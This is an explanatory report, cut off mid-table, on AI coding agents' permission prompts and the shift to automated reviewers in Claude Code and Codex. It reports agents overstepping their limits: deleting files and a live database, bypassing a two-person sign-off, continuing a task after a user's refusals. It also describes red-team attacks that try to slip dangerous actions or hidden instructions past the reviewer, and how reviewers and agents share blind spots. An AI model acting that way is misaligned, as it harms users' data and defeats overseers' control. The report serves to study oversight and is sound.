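Programmers who use AI coding agents also work through a queue of approval requests, which can number hundreds a day. The best-documented case is Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. It used to ask a person before most actions that could change something. By November 2026, its interactive sessions normally started with a second AI model making those decisions.

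### How a coding agent asks permission

A coding agent consists of a language model and a program, called a harness, that carries out what the model proposes. Suppose a programmer asks the agent to fix a failing test. The work then runs in a loop:

1. The model proposes an action, such as editing a file or running a command in the shell, the text interface that can start almost any program on the computer.
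2. The harness compares the action with its rules, which allow some actions and block others.
3. If the rules call for a person, the harness pauses and displays a permission prompt with the proposed command or edit.
4. The programmer refuses, approves once, or approves and chooses not to see that kind of request again.
5. The harness runs an approved action and passes the result to the model, which proposes the next one.

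A session can repeat this loop hundreds of times, and the agent normally has the same access to the computer as the programmer. The programmer may also be unable to tell from the prompt what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains.

A *sandbox* reduces the need for approval prompts by limiting what the agent can reach. For example, it might confine the agent to one folder and cut off the internet.

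### How Claude Code stopped asking

Users who tired of Claude Code's approval prompts could avoid them in several ways. They could write an *allow rule*, a standing permission for one type of command. They could set up a sandbox, which cut prompts by 84% according to an Anthropic figure in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). They could also switch on bypass mode, which removes nearly all checks. Anthropic named one setting for this `--dangerously-skip-permissions`.

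In March 2026 Anthropic added *auto mode*, in which an automated reviewer approves or blocks actions. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says Anthropic meant the mode for people already skipping approval prompts, and for tasks where careful approval took more effort than the extra safety was worth. Sandboxes were safe but needed a lot of configuration and broke tasks that required the internet.

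| Date in 2026 | What a new session started with |
|---|---|
| Before March | A person approves most commands and file changes |
| March | The same, with the automated reviewer as an option |
| From 14 August | The automated reviewer, on the Pro, Max and Team plans |
| Late October | The automated reviewer in most other Claude apps too, on those plans |
| By 12 November | The automated reviewer in interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan |

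The August and October dates come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and the November date comes from the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Some sessions still start in manual mode, including those in organisations that use Anthropic's settings for American health-privacy law. Users can switch back to manual approval at any time, and those who had already chosen a different starting mode keep it unless they agree to change.

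Anthropic's change to the default was a delegation, because the company announced it and named the new approver. Much of the drift had already happened as users changed their own settings.

### What users did with the prompts

Users accepted 93% of permission prompts, Anthropic reported in March. In August it gave a figure of 97%. Many people had also arranged to see fewer prompts:

- By June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.
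- 62% had used bypass mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command.
- 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

Many of the allow rules were extremely broad. Anthropic reported that 5% of users allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any program written in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. If those are shares of all active users, almost half had given the agent nearly unlimited standing permission. If they are shares of only the users with allow rules, about a quarter of active users had done so.

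These settings are stronger evidence of loosening than the approval rate, which could be high even if users review requests carefully. If one request in 100 is dangerous, a careful user who refuses it and two unnecessary ones approves 97%. A careless user who refuses three in 100 at random also approves 97%, but lets through nearly all the dangerous ones.

The rise in the approval rate from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret. Newer models may have made fewer bad requests, and Anthropic may not have counted the same users or prompts both times. However, allow rules remove mostly routine requests from the queue. If users had examined the remaining requests as carefully as before, their approval rate should have fallen, unless the requests had improved.

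Claude Code can describe what it intends to do before it starts, and users rejected 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of single actions. A plan is written in ordinary language and covers the whole task, so a programmer can easily tell whether it is what they wanted. Rejecting one also takes little effort, because the agent revises it. The difference shows that the same people will object when they have something they can judge, although they probably rejected many plans because they wanted something different, rather than because the plans were dangerous.

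### How the automated reviewer decides

Claude Code doesn't send every action to the reviewer. In the March version, reading files and editing files inside the project went ahead without review, because reading changes nothing and programmers can usually undo edits with their version-control software. The reviewer handled the rest, including most shell commands and internet requests, in two stages:

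1. A model gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt.
2. If the answer is to block, the model looks again and reasons through the case before deciding.

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so that the agent could not talk the reviewer into a bad decision. It also removed the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker might have hidden instructions.

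When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person for approval. In one case at Anthropic, the agent tried to stop processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and had prepared deletions that would have destroyed other people's work in progress. The reviewer flagged the commands before they ran.

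Auto mode also suspends the broadest allow rules until the user leaves it. Anthropic's list of suspended rules includes blanket permission for shell commands and for Python programs. Whether the new default tightened or loosened approval depends on what each user did before. It brought back a check on each Python program for users who had allowed them all, but it replaced the user's own check with a machine's for those who had read every prompt.

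### What the reviewer missed in March

Anthropic tested the March version on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted, such as by deleting something without being asked. The reviewer let through about nine of them, or 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

The first stage alone would have missed only 6.6% of dangerous actions, but it blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding the second stage cut those false alarms to 0.4%. Anthropic accepted more missed dangers in return for far fewer interruptions, which is much the same choice a busy human approver makes.

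In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. It also sometimes relied on the user's earlier approval of a similar action. The FBI unit that sent exigent letters likewise relied on past acceptance.

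The 52 cases can't show whether people would have done better. Anthropic found them because an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out any dangerous action that nobody noticed. This omission probably makes people look more careful than they are.

In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully approved every action. In August, it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, but by then users on the main plans had to switch out of the default mode to do so.

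### The test with 1,053 people

Anthropic's main evidence for changing the default was an experiment with planted errors. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who believed they were joining a coding study. The testers worked with Claude Code in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the automated reviewer.

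The testers caught 13.6% and the reviewer caught 89%. Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Reviewer blocked it | Reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the testers and the reviewer to approve would have caught 943 commands, only six more than the reviewer caught alone. The testers refused 5% of the commands that the reviewer missed, compared with 13.6% overall, so the two tended to miss the same ones, which makes a second approval less useful. But people might read requests more carefully than these testers did if they saw only the few that a reviewer had found doubtful.

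Testers also caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% of those that came early to about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The reviewer's rate stayed the same. Habit is the obvious explanation, but part of the drop could reflect which testers reached the later prompts. People who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so unless the researchers chose the timing at random, the late group may have contained more careless testers from the start.

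Baggage screeners in the laboratory missed 30% of rare targets, whereas these testers missed 86% of dangerous commands. The screeners knew they were looking for something, but the testers thought their job was to write code, as programmers at work normally do.

### How far to trust the comparison

The testers had little to lose, since they were not working on their own code and no command could harm anything they cared about. Someone about to delete their employer's customer records would probably read more carefully. But the testers knew they were being watched, which usually makes people more careful, and the commands were meant to be easy to recognise.

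Anthropic also sells the product and benefits when people use it for longer. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default. Anthropic says customers on its business plans who use auto mode also submit about 25% more code changes.

Anthropic's account of the experiment omits the rate of false alarms, which is a more important gap. That rate matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would catch 100% of dangerous commands. The 0.4% rate from March suggests that this reviewer is far from blocking everything, but it comes from an earlier version and from Anthropic's own employees.

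Still, the difference between 13.6% and 89% is too large for these problems to explain easily. If people with real work at stake caught three times as large a share as the testers did, they would still catch only 41%. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports a similar result from an experiment in which Yan had 113 people supervise a simulated day of agent actions. People had explicitly approved most of the actions in which the agent overreached. There is good evidence that an automated reviewer outperforms people who click through prompts, but much less evidence about how it compares with an engineer who slows down for a few dangerous commands.

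Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. Anthropic took sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, and used a model to grade the harm and judge whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and Anthropic advised them to review the most sensitive work by hand. Manual sessions may therefore have had more serious harm because they involved riskier work.

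Some of Anthropic's customers followed that advice. Vorwerck quotes Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, who leaves auto mode and checks each action when he works on live systems. At the self-driving company Nuro, Kai Zhou uses auto mode for all his coding, often with three or four sessions running at once, but reviews comments on colleagues' code before the agent posts them. Both still approve actions themselves when a mistake would affect other people or be hard to undo. Anthropic selected these accounts for its own website, so they don't show how common the habit is.

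Outside testers also attacked the reviewer. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, wrote dangerous actions designed to get past it. The reviewer missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Another company, Trajectory Labs, hid malicious instructions in material the agent would read. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models without a reviewer, so the result is mostly due to the models.

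### Codex made a similar change, but not by default

OpenAI's Codex asks for approval less often because it normally runs in a sandbox, where it can edit files and run routine commands freely. It asks before it does anything outside the sandbox, such as using the internet. Even so, OpenAI's own staff took the same shortcuts. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizeable minority had allowed every command beginning with "python". Others gave the agent full access or approved commands they did not fully understand.

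OpenAI released its own automated reviewer in April 2026. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate its effect with 10,000 actions inside the company:

- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval.
- The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven.
- After four of those refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue. In the other three cases it stopped and asked the user.

With the reviewer, a person therefore decided only three requests, instead of the 720 that manual approval would have required. In a separate sample, the reviewer approved 99.1% of requests to leave the sandbox, more than the 97% that Anthropic treated as a sign of reflex approval in people. This again shows that an approval rate is weak evidence of how well requests are reviewed. The share of bad actions caught is a better guide. OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent went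 too far, close to the 89% in Anthropic's experiment, although the cases were different.

Codex's reviewer, unlike Claude Code's, can read the agent's messages and the results of its actions, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. This gives it more context but also more text that might mislead it. Trębacz and colleagues found that testers had sometimes tricked the reviewer into approving commands, and warned that it would not reliably stop a model that hides its intentions.

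OpenAI calls its automated reviewer "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", since the sandbox stays the same and only the approver changes. It has also been slower to make automated review standard. Its undated permissions guide, *权限*, recommends starting with the mode that asks the user for approval. In the desktop app, users have to turn on the automated reviewer in the settings before they can choose it.

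Other agents had different starting points. When Zhong and colleagues compared six of them, Gemini CLI and the Copilot agent in Microsoft's VS Code editor asked before changing a project's files, while OpenCode did not. Cursor allowed its built-in tools to change files even outside the project. Cursor and GitHub's Copilot CLI also offer modes that skip all approvals. Some products never asked about actions that Claude Code once asked a person to approve every time, so the move away from human approval can't be measured from a single baseline.

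### What programmers say they do

Independent surveys support the companies' picture of weak review, but they also show that people vary a great deal. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, researchers interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. In the survey:

- 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully.
- 33.6% said they skimmed them.
- 20.6% said they approved by default.
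- 33.6% said they had become less careful over time.
- 22.4% refused to give blanket permission and wanted the agent to ask every time.

Respondents could choose more than one answer. They also described their own behaviour, so the true share of careful readers is probably lower. Anthropic's testers would have been a good check, but nobody asked them how carefully they thought they had read.

More than three-quarters of participants said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. One interviewee became more careful after reading horror stories about agents, while another stopped caring because the requests all looked alike. A programmer with three hours to deliver some work said, "I'm not going to read anything."

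One interviewee refused several of Codex's requests, after which it stopped asking but carried on with the task. The interviewee couldn't tell whether Codex had found a permitted way to do the work or had got round the refusals.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers about seven types of agent action, such as running destructive commands or reading secret files. 64% often approved at least one type without close review. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, which was not a significant difference. Reviewing the finished code can't replace checking the actions, because an agent can leak a password without leaving a trace in the code.

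Developers who knew about the dangers didn't seem to review agents' actions more carefully. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. Wu and colleagues still found this difference after allowing for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have explained it because heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more requests. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported approving six of the seven types of action less carefully than other developers did.

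Some users have replaced part of their advance approval with monitoring. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions showing that experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% of respondents said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. Monitoring can work well if users can undo a mistake, but it comes too late for a leaked password.

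### What the failure reports add

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, dated from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. Human review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions go ahead automatically, and in 31, the approval prompt had not given enough information for a sensible decision. A few reports fell into both groups. In one case, a Cursor user turned off deletion protection so that the agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

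The 80 reports involving automatic approval are 28% of the total, but they don't show that it makes damage more likely. A quarter of Claude Code sessions in mid-2026 started with checks bypassed. If users of other agents behaved similarly, automatic approval was about as common in ordinary use as in the reports. People are also more likely to report a wiped disk than a small mistake. The researchers found more failures in the model and the harness than in the user's review, and the harness was a factor in 218 reports. More careful users would therefore have prevented only some of the damage.

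Nearly all the reports also date from before auto mode existed, so they can't show how well automated reviewers work in practice.

In 44 of the 695 failures that Wang and colleagues studied, authority delegated for one purpose spread to others. The agent was acting largely on its own in 28 of these cases, including the Kiro outage at Amazon. In another of the 44, Microsoft's Copilot continued to return material from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had made them private, because it still had the copies. The cases came from public incident databases, so they show that this kind of failure happens but not how often.

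In the Kiro case, the agent had inherited an engineer's access and could bypass the two-person sign-off, so asking for approval would not have been enough. Claude Code's reviewer made a related mistake in March when it wrongly applied a user's earlier consent to a new action. Both failures came from treating permission for one thing as permission for another, so replacing the human approver with a machine does not by itself prevent them.

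## What does the pattern predict for AI agents?

Suppose a company runs 100 AI agents, and each takes 30 consequential actions an hour, such as changing a customer's record or sending a payment. That makes 3,000 approval requests an hour. A person who spends 30 seconds on each can read 120 an hour, or 4%. Reading them all would take 25 people. One person working alone would have 1.2 seconds for each request, the same time Cigna's doctors reportedly spent on each denial.

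If the number of agents doubles and the staff stays the same, that person still reads 120 requests an hour, which is now 2% of the total. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and the person picks requests at random and recognises every dangerous one they read. Before the doubling, the agents make 24 dangerous requests in an eight-hour day, and the person finds about one. Afterwards, the agents make 48, and the person still finds about one. The number of dangerous requests that nobody reads rises from about 23 to about 47 a day.

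An automated reviewer postpones the problem. In OpenAI's internal example, a person had to decide only three of the 720 requests that needed approval. At that rate, 3,000 requests an hour would leave about 12 for a person. At 30 seconds each, those would take six minutes, so the number of agents could double three times and one person could still keep up. But the requests that reach a person are likely to be the hard ones. If each takes five minutes, 12 would fill the hour, and if the number of agents then doubled, the company would have to hire more reviewers or have them read less carefully.

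### Five predictions that could fail

| Prediction | Why it should happen | Sign to watch | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval moves from single actions to plans, then to classes of action | One decision covers more work | Share of actions that a standing permission covers | The share stays level as agents multiply |
| Approval thresholds rise after quiet periods | People treat a lack of accidents as proof of safety | Time between the last incident and each loosening | Loosening is just as common soon after an incident |
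| Incidents bring resets that fade | Attention moves on, but the extra check still costs time | Exceptions to the new rule each quarter | Exceptions are still rare two years later |
| Machines take over routine approval | It is the cheapest way to clear the queue | Share of requests that a person decides | The share stays level or rises |
| People keep the signature and the blame | Someone has to answer for the harm, and software can't | Whom the incident report blames, and who could have prevented the harm | Reports usually blame whoever designed the system |

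Machines have already taken over much of the routine approval in Claude Code. Cursor also has an automated reviewer. The company reports that it blocks about 4% of the actions it checks, and that only about 7% of chats using it interrupt the user. But Anthropic designed its reviewer never to approve certain actions, such as sending a user's secrets to an outside site. Users who want to take one of these actions have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. If Anthropic shortens that list over the years, machines will be taking over more than routine approval.

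The evidence on broader approvals is mixed. Standing permissions for shell commands are common in Claude Code, but many users seem to have gone straight from approving single actions to approving whole classes, without relying on plans in between. People don't always want broad permissions, either. In Yan's experiment, participants could write rules in advance for a simulated day of agent actions. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, they set most of the rules to "ask", so they still had to make those decisions later. The paper also describes an experiment in which 48 people preferred checkpoints during a task to a single confirmation at the end. Users may therefore drift into broad permissions by clicking "don't ask again" when they are busy, rather than by deciding they want them.

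The best evidence on quiet periods comes from drug companies. *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler, 2015) tested a model in which serious errors push firms towards safety and away from efficiency and innovation, until the firms swing back. The study covered 146 firms between 1997 and 2004, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *After catastrophic failure, why don't some organizations learn?* After a serious drug error, a firm ran more extensive clinical trials and published more about the results, but this extra caution then declined. UT Austin (2016) lists possible reasons, including staff turnover, new executives and a long spell without serious errors.

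This supports the predictions about quiet periods and fading resets, but a drug trial takes years and an agent's action takes seconds. Nobody has yet compared the dates when agent approvals were loosened with the dates of incidents. Anthropic says it changed Claude Code's default because of its test results, which is a different reason from a quiet period.

After its Kiro outage, Amazon tightened approval by introducing "mandatory peer review for production access". The Stack pointed out that the company had not said who counted as a peer, or whether the rule covered access by an agent. Outsiders can't tell whether the rule has since weakened.

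### Where the analogy breaks

Requests for approval can multiply faster with AI agents than with soldiers or clerks, who take months to recruit and train. A company can start another 100 agents in minutes. Approval rules can also loosen faster. In the air war against ISIS, it took about a year and a half from the first bombs before colonels could call for fire. Anthropic made its automated reviewer the default on its main plans five months after first offering it.

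Agents can also leave much better records than strike cells did. Software can log every request, who approved it and what happened next, so a company could track most of the signs in the table from its own data. But a log is useful only if it is accurate and somebody examines it. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 62.6% of survey respondents had doubted whether an agent was really taking the actions it claimed to take. One interviewee could not tell what an agent's sub-agents (helpers it starts for parts of a task) were doing.

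Programmers can also undo many of an agent's file edits in seconds, unlike a password leak, so carefully approving each edit may not be worth the time.

The biggest difference is that software can approve actions, and Anthropic's experiment suggests that it doesn't tire as people do. But people still set how strict an automated reviewer is, and they hear more complaints about false alarms than about dangers that nobody noticed, so they have the same reason to loosen approval as a busy finance director does. A single change could loosen or tighten approval for every user on the same day, whereas an army that wanted to tighten it would have to change the habits of thousands of officers.

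### Is it bad if people stop approving?

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers is the best evidence that a tireless reviewer does better than an inattentive person. But it tested people with Claude Code's existing permission prompts, so it can't show how well they would do with a better design.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that agent design causes much of the inattention. Users have to do their own work and supervise the agent at the same time. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than they can read them. Users also get out of practice, the problem that Bainbridge described in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues call this effect "oversight degrades the overseer", and warn that training could make it worse:

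1. A tired user approves a plan because it reads smoothly.
2. The developer counts the approval as a success and uses it to train the next model.
3. That model produces even smoother plans, with less in them to make anyone stop and think.
4. Users approve those plans more readily.

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to give the overseer's needs as much weight as the agent's abilities. One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people a page to judge, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan already under way, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. Another objection is that better-trained models will make oversight unnecessary. They answer that much of this training relies on people's ratings, and people tend to prefer fluent, agreeable answers even when such answers make them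 less sceptical.

The evidence for short-term fatigue is fairly good, since Anthropic's testers did worse as their sessions went on. There is less evidence that people lose skills over months of supervising agents. Mitchell and colleagues rely mainly on research on other kinds of automation and on early studies of chatbots, including one that measured brain connectivity in people writing essays. They present the training loop as a possibility and have not measured it. Experience may also teach people to supervise differently, since experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent more often.

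### Can a rule requiring human oversight do harm?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents and argued that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. People mostly can't do the checking the rules expect of them, but the promise of a human check reassures officials and the public, so agencies can adopt algorithms that would otherwise face closer scrutiny.

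Green gives the example of a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a program that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that there is no reason to use a score that can't affect the sentence, and that if it can, the court should have asked whether it was accurate and fair enough.

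Green's evidence that people are poor overseers is strong but not uniform. Police in London thought a facial recognition system's matches were right three times as often as they were, but staff using a child-welfare algorithm in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of its errors.

It is harder to prove that oversight rules legitimise bad systems, because that requires knowing which systems agencies would have rejected without the rules. The Loomis case is good evidence, since the court made permission to use the system depend on the judge's discretion, but one ruling can't show how often this happens.

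Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm, show evidence that any human oversight works, and win public approval first, rather than simply let the algorithm decide alone. The same demand for evidence makes sense for automated reviewers. A company that gives agents access to its payment system because an automated reviewer checks their actions should know how well that reviewer performs on payments, since most of the published tests involve code.

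### Why the nearest person takes the blame

A person whose approval prevents very little harm can still be the one blamed when harm occurs. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compared such people to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. A *moral crumple zone* protects the technology instead, because the blame falls on a person who had little control over it.

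In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. The control room had no direct gauge for the reactor's water level, so they estimated it from a tank that gave a misleading reading. Managers had also kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with a clogged pipe. Early headlines still blamed human error. The operators did make the accident worse, but Elish argued that the focus on them hid the decisions of designers, managers and regulators.

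Elish chose a few famous accidents, which can't show how common the pattern is, but experiments give the pattern some support. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, ran four studies with about 1,800 people. Participants imagined that a two-member team at a bank had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants, and that it was unclear which member had caused it. They assigned the human 7 to 14 more points of responsibility out of 100 when the other member was an AI than when it was a person. They did this even when they imagined themselves as the human.

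People judge differently when the AI has clearly chosen the harmful action. In the first experiment of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 participants blamed the AI more than the user when the user set a harmless goal and the AI chose a harmful way to reach it. A permission prompt could change that judgement, because the user would have agreed to the action even though the AI still chose it.

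Blaming the AI may not help the user for long, since a court can't make software pay. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two cases each. The jurors gave the AI some of the fault in 97 of 389 usable judgements. They were then told that the AI could not legally bear any fault, and they divided it again. The user's share, the victim's share or both rose in 71 of the 97 judgements.

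Much of that rise came from everyone's share growing to fill the gap. The user or victim received more than a proportional share of the blame in 26 judgements, about a quarter of those that had blamed the AI. So blame does sometimes shift from the machine to the people around it, but most of these jurors did not shift it disproportionately to the user or victim.

Amazon's account of the Kiro outage partly fits Elish's description. Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It told The Stack that Kiro asks for permission by default, and that the engineer was using a role with broader access than expected. The broader access explains how the agent could do the damage, and a person with the same access could have done it too. But calling it "user error" draws attention to the engineer and away from whoever designed a system that let one role bypass a two-person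 check. Amazon responded by changing its access rules, which suggests that the problem went beyond one user.

### When the agent and its reviewer miss the same things

An automated reviewer is most useful when it notices what the agent overlooks. If both use the same model or similar training data, they may overlook the same things. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, describes this risk with a formula from older research on software faults:

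$$P_{\text{esc}} = \mathbb{E}[b]\,\mathbb{E}[t] + \operatorname{Cov}(b,t)$$

Here $b$ is the chance that the agent makes a dangerous mistake in a given situation, and $t$ is the chance that the reviewer misses it. $P_{\text{esc}}$ is the share of all requests that are dangerous and get through. If the two chances are unrelated, $P_{\text{esc}}$ equals the average of $b$ times the average of $t$. The covariance raises $P_{\text{esc}}$ when the situations that confuse the agent also tend to confuse the reviewer.

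Suppose the agent proposes something dangerous once in 1,000 requests, and the reviewer misses 11% of dangerous requests, as in Anthropic's experiment. If their mistakes are unrelated, 11 dangerous actions get through in every 100,000 requests. But suppose a tenth of situations are hard for both the agent and the reviewer. In those, the agent proposes something dangerous 5.5 times in 1,000 requests, and the reviewer misses 65% of the dangerous requests. In the other situations, the agent does so 0.5 times in 1,000, and the reviewer misses 5%. The averages across all situations are the same as before, but 38 dangerous actions get through in every 100,000 requests. For the company with 3,000 requests an hour, that is more than one an hour instead of one every three hours.

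Ghanem cites several findings that make this plausible. In a classic experiment, 27 programs that people had written independently failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. Two studies from 2026 found much the same with coding agents. Other researchers found that language models' errors become more alike as the models improve. But Ghanem acknowledges that nobody has directly measured shared failures across models that write, defend and test software.

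Anthropic's experiment can't measure the problem either, because the researchers planted the dangerous commands. Ghanem's test would compare how often a reviewer misses the agent's own mistakes with how often it misses planted ones. Anthropic's reviewer missed 17% of Claude's real oversteps in March and 11% of planted commands in August. The difference could reflect shared blind spots, but it could also reflect the improvements Anthropic made to the reviewer between the two tests, or planted commands that were easier to recognise.

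An automated reviewer from the same company as the agent can still be useful. In Trajectory Labs' tests for Anthropic, hidden instructions succeeded in 19% of attempts against an OpenAI model with full access to the computer, and in about 6% when Codex's automated reviewer was on. Some of the improvement may have come from Codex's sandbox, which full access turns off.

Adding a person doesn't guarantee an independent check. Ghanem warns that people who see the machine's verdict before forming their own view are no longer independent of the machine. Anthropic's testers tended to miss the same commands as the automated reviewer, even though they hadn't seen its verdict. A company that relies on people to catch its automated reviewer's mistakes therefore needs to test them on those mistakes, because their results on other dangerous requests may overstate how many of the reviewer's mistakes they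 would catch.

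## Which designs keep approval from eroding?

Designs can strengthen approval by adding another approver or by addressing the causes of drift: long queues, limits that are easy to waive, approvers who are too junior, fading attention, and permissions that last longer than the reasons for them.

### Fewer requests

Confining an agent is the most common way to shorten the approval queue. Codex's sandbox, for example, lets most actions run without anyone's approval. But some useful tasks need access that the sandbox blocks, so users widen it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* calls this "scope creep". Of the 21 agent products it examined, 16 let users set such boundaries, but none had a systematic way to narrow them again after users repeatedly clicked "always allow". In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a live database, which the paper traces to a sandbox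 that gave the agent write access to production systems during development work.

Designers can also make actions reversible, so that nobody has to approve them beforehand. Deleted files can go to a bin for 30 days, and emails can wait ten minutes before they leave. An approver with 50 minutes a day for 100 requests has 30 seconds for each. If 90 of those actions become reversible, the approver can spend five minutes on each of the other ten. Reversibility requires storage and adds delay, and the protection disappears if nobody looks before the time runs out or if the agent can empty the bin itself.

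Asking people to approve whole plans also cuts the number of decisions, and Claude Code's users rejected far more plans than single actions. But a plan can't cover what the agent encounters while carrying it out. Someone might approve "check the supplier invoices and send the auditor the totals", and then an instruction hidden in one invoice could lead the agent to send the full records.

### When people write the rules beforehand

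Users could instead decide whole classes of requests in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this in August 2026 on 113 US residents who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions. The user's tasks required 11 of these, and the other seven went too far, for example by buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

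One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, a model let eight actions through and sent ten to the person, including all seven that went too far. A third group wrote four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| Design | People | Oversteps blocked | Permission prompts | Time spent |
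|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person decides every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Model screens first | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Person writes rules first | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

People who wrote rules were the least protected. After statistical adjustment, the share of oversteps they blocked was 20 percentage points lower than for people who decided every action, with a plausible range of 8 to 32 points. The gap with model screening was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

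The rules caused little of the harm. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most of the oversteps back to them as prompts. They approved 133 of the 199 oversteps they saw, and the few "allow" rules let through another 15. If these participants had refused prompts as often as the people who decided every action, their design would have blocked about 61% of the oversteps, slightly more than were blocked when people decided every action.

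It is less clear why they approved so much. Part of the reason may be that participants who had written "never" didn't see those prompts, which left a more permissive group answering them. But that can't explain all of it. Of the 35 participants, 31 chose "ask" for spending money, and 19 of those bought the lounge pass. Even if the other four would have refused it, the approval rate would be 54%, compared with 32% among people who decided every action. People may have felt that writing rules had already dealt with the risk, though Yan did not test this. Yan also added people to this group after random assignment had ended, and nobody had real money at stake.

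The "never" rules stopped all 31 oversteps they covered. But people chose "never" for only 16 of the 140 rules, probably because such rules can also block actions they want. "Never spend money", for example, would have blocked the airport ride the user had asked for. More people might choose a narrower rule, such as "never buy anything I haven't named".

The screening model sent every overstep to a person, but people approved 46% of them. The prompts described each action neutrally and gave no reason for the referral. People might reject more oversteps if the prompts included the model's reasons for referring them.

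### Showing what an approval would complete

A permission prompt usually describes only the next step, which may look harmless without the earlier ones. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and asks to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so the prompt gives no sign of a problem.

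Their alternative keeps a record of where each file came from. Before the agent sends anything, the screen shows the user's original instruction word for word, the exact file and recipient, and the combined effect, for example that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and approving would send it to the auditor. The approver can open the log entries behind that statement, and the screen leaves the decision to them.

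Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers one of four screens. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
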